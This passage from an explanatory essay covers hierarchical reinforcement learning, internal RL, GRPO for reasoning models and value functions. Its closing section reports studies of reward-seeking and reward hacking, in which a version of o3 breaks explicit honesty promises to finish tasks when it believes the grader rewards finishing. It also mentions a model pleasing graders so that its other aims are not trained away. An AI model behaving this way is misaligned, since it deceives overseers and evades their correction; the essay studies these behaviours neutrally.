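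For the grid, the sequence model was a six-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers applied probes to it, as others had done with AlphaZero, to see whether its internal activity revealed the recorded agent's current sub-goal. The probes were about 30% accurate in the early layers and about 50% accurate around the middle of the network, compared with about 25% for guessing among four sub-goals. Perfect accuracy was impossible because an agent's first few moves often suit several destinations. The probes assigned more probability to the correct sub-goal as the agent's moves made its destination clearer.

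Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether changing this activity would change behaviour. They trained a small controller for each sub-goal, which adjusts the activity e at one layer:

e ← e + Ue

Here e is a list of 256 numbers, and U is a matrix specific to the sub-goal. The rest of the model stayed fixed. When the researchers switched on the right controllers in the right order, the model had a high success rate on the longer, unfamiliar tasks. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network. The model could therefore combine its behaviours for reaching sub-goals in new ways, which a probe alone could not have shown.

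### Finding the sub-goals without labels

Those controllers relied on labels that told the researchers which sub-goal each recorded agent was pursuing. To remove the labels, they added a second network, the metacontroller, which produces a code of eight numbers that determines U. At each step it updates the code:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

Here z̃ is a newly proposed code and β is a switch between 0 and 1. When β is 0, the old code stays, and when β is 1, the new code replaces it.

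The metacontroller learned by helping the fixed sequence model predict recorded actions. During this stage it had access to the whole recording, including the future, so its codes could indicate where the agent was going. A penalty limited how much information the codes could carry, which favoured sending a code once and keeping it until the destination changed. The switch settled close to 0 or 1 and flipped almost exactly when the recorded agent started a new sub-goal, although the training data did not mark those moments.

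Each code therefore works much like an option, with the sequence model supplying the behaviour and the switch determining when it stops. However, individual codes were not very reliable. When the researchers took codes that had been active as the ant reached a given colour and inserted them partway through other episodes, the ant reached the intended colour in 36% of episodes, up from 23%. For a transition that never occurred in training, the share rose from 10% to 24%.

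The sequence model had to learn to predict actions before the metacontroller could find useful codes. When the researchers trained the two together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start, so one code covered the whole task. Option-critic can fail in the same way when one option controls the whole task.

### Learning from one reward at the end

The test tasks gave a reward of 1 for completing the whole list and 0 otherwise. Kobayashi and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the sequence model, letting it explore one action at a time. Its initial chance of success was about one in a million, so only about one in a thousand batches of 1,024 attempts would contain a success. The model kept reproducing sequences from its training data instead of trying new combinations of sub-goals, and it never learned the tasks.

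In their own method, internal RL, a new policy chooses a code, and the sequence model acts on it until the switch triggers another choice. If every code led reliably to one of the four sub-goals, random choices would produce the right six in a row once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments, though the ant's score was measured relative to the agents that supplied the recordings, and those agents completed the test task only 70% of the time. Every other method in the comparison failed to learn within a million episodes.

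Results from one of those methods suggest that hierarchy is useful for more than exploration. The method chose a new code at every step instead of keeping one until the switch flipped. It began with a comparatively high success rate but did not build on its successes. Exploration produced some rewards, but the method had to assign credit for each one across a long series of choices, most of which had little to do with the outcome, whereas internal RL had only a few choices to credit.

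No critic was involved. The training signal for each attempt was its reward compared with the average for the batch:

A = (R − mean reward)/(standard deviation + δ)

The constant δ prevents division by zero. Every choice in an attempt receives the same A, so the agent never learns that reaching the third colour is worth more than reaching the second. The sub-goals have their own behaviour and stopping rule, as the third sense requires, but they did not come from a value function.

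The sub-goals came from the agents in the recordings. In the grid, a program had calculated the shortest routes between the listed colours. For the ant, another agent had learned by PPO, with a signal showing which way to go and an extra reward for going that way. The experimenters had therefore set the sub-goals, and the sequence model recovered them from behaviour. Imitation may not be the only source of such structure, since Kobayashi and colleagues cite studies in which networks trained by reinforcement learning to play the puzzle game Sokoban developed planning routines. They also caution that their own tasks were small and controlled, and that internal RL has not yet been tried on large language models.

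### Reasoning models and the final answer

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described their training to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). The model may take hundreds of thousands of actions or thoughts to produce a solution. A grader then scores the solution, and that score is used to train the model on every action that led to it. In this simple form, the model learns nothing until it completes the solution.

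Many systems do this without a critic by comparing several answers to the same question, a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) used groups of 16 answers. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the formula above gives each correct answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every word of the correct answers more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely.

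This can reinforce a sub-goal without estimating its value. Suppose that six of the answers begin by simplifying the equation, and that simplifying helps.

| | Answers | Correct | Average training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifies first | 6 | 3 | +0.58 |
| Does not simplify | 10 | 1 | −0.35 |

On average, training makes simplifying more likely. AlphaZero also learned from final results, but it learned a prediction it could apply to any position, whereas here only the policy changes. The group's average estimates the value of the question, which is the model's current chance of answering correctly, but there is no estimate for any later point in the answer.

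The signal is therefore crude. If a model follows a wrong approach for 2,000 words, notices the mistake and still gets the right answer, all 2,000 words receive +1.73. Only comparison with many other answers can show that the wrong approach was a waste. If all 16 answers are wrong, every signal is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, however close some of the answers came.

### What was there before reinforcement learning

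A reasoning model often writes out its sub-goals, for instance that it will first find the radius and then the area. It may have learned to do this before it received any reward. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture on how developers train these models, describes training first on web text, then on examples of step-by-step reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning. Lambert says it is unclear whether any base model with little ability to reason in steps still exists.

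DeepSeek came closer to a clean test with R1-Zero, which it trained by GRPO directly from a base model, without first training it on reasoning examples. According to Lambert, DeepSeek then used R1-Zero to seed the reasoning behaviour of its main model, R1. Reward on final answers can therefore greatly strengthen step-by-step reasoning. But the reward may not have created the sub-goals, because the base model had already learned from text in which people solve problems in stages.

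In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues studied the starting point more directly by giving two small language models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, the same reinforcement learning on a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more. Before training, it already showed habits such as checking its work and setting sub-goals, which Llama mostly lacked. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it caught up, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. The reward seems to have amplified useful habits already present. But the study treated four habits together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from sub-goals.

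Reinforcement learning changes a model's tables of weights. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, split each change into components ordered by size and found that keeping only the largest recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This fits the idea that training mostly strengthens abilities the model already has, since wholly new skills might need a more complicated change. It is not proof, because even a simple change to the weights can affect behaviour in many ways.

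Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in Kobayashi and colleagues' tasks because it had almost no successes to amplify. Their sequence model could already reach every sub-goal, but it almost never reached them in the required order.

### The case for critics and rewards for steps

Sutskever told Patel that value functions could make this training more efficient. Like Sutton, he first gave the example of a piece captured in chess. He then described a model that spends a thousand steps on an approach to a problem and concludes that the approach is unpromising. A value function would let the model learn from this immediately, long before it had a solution to grade, and make it less likely to choose that approach again.

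The example is demanding because the critic has to detect that the approach is failing, and the resulting error then has to reach a decision made a thousand steps earlier. With λ = 0.95, which Smith used in chess, an error that far away would be scaled by 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. The method would have to use a λ very close to 1 or treat the whole approach as a single decision, as an option does.

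Patel raised another difficulty, which he attributed to DeepSeek's R1 paper. There are so many possible lines of reasoning that it may be hard to learn the value of a half-finished one. A programmer may also start with a wrong idea and later correct it, so a poor position can still lead to a good result. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning", and that he expected developers to use value functions in future if they weren't already.

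Rewards for individual steps offer one way to test his view. In 2024 Amrith Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step of a mathematical solution for progress, which they measured as the change in another model's chance of reaching the right answer. If that model succeeds in 20% of attempts when it continues from just before a step and 70% when it continues from just after, the step's progress is 0.5. Reinforcement learning with these rewards needed about a fifth as many samples as with a model that scored only whole answers, and accuracy was more than 6% higher.

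Like the forager's TD errors, such rewards depend on the change in value rather than its level. The experiment supports predicting the outcome from intermediate points, but it isn't specific evidence for bootstrapping, because completing a partial solution many times and counting the correct results is a Monte Carlo method.

Patel also suggested that a language model acting as a judge might count as a value function. It functions as one only if it predicts, from unfinished work, how well the result will turn out. A judge that grades a finished answer supplies the reward instead.

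Sutskever conceded that anything a model can do with a value function it can also do without one, "just more slowly". This agrees with the forager example, where Monte Carlo and TD learning could arrive at the same values. In practice, though, learning can be so slow that the model never succeeds. A critic would not have helped the model that succeeded once in a million attempts either, since a critic cannot learn to predict reward before any reward has occurred.

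### Pleasing the grader

Different training tasks call for different sub-goals, but they all have a grader, so a model that works out what graders reward can use the same strategy across tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which is getting high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because a grader might notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

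Ordinary behaviour can't reveal whether a model seeks reward when the grader rewards what the developer wants, just as seeking keys and seeking reward looked alike in mazes with too few keys. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies programming tasks in which finishing meant breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

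They tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise at about the same rate as in the first column (87%). The documents about honest graders changed this rate, which suggests that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it expected to be rewarded.

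The late version might simply have absorbed the documents better. To check, the researchers used harmless matters of programming style and set other authorities against each other, with no grader involved. Across 14 programming tests, the preference for the grader tended to grow during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed little. Better absorption should have increased both. In a separate test of the open language model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in a version trained to cheat.

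The effect found in o3 may not generalize to other models trained with reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Differences in the models or their training could explain the different results.

One proposed difference is the variety of training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, including reward-seeking. If a run has 10,000 episodes of one task, a trick specific to that task and a general habit of working out what the grader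 rewards can each get 10,000 episodes of practice. If the episodes are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each specific trick can get only 100, while the general habit can still get 10,000.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. These arguments support Christiano's side of the dispute over whether agents pursue reward, at least for models that can reason about graders. The keys agent had no comparable way to represent a grader.

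A model might please the grader for its own sake, or as a sub-goal, because it expects a high score to protect some other aim from being trained away. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish between the two. Their results concern which aims a reward encourages, and none of them requires the model to have a critic. The value of food in the forager's table could change only after the forager had eaten and either received the reward or not, whereas the copies of o3 changed their behaviour after reading about a reward they had never received.
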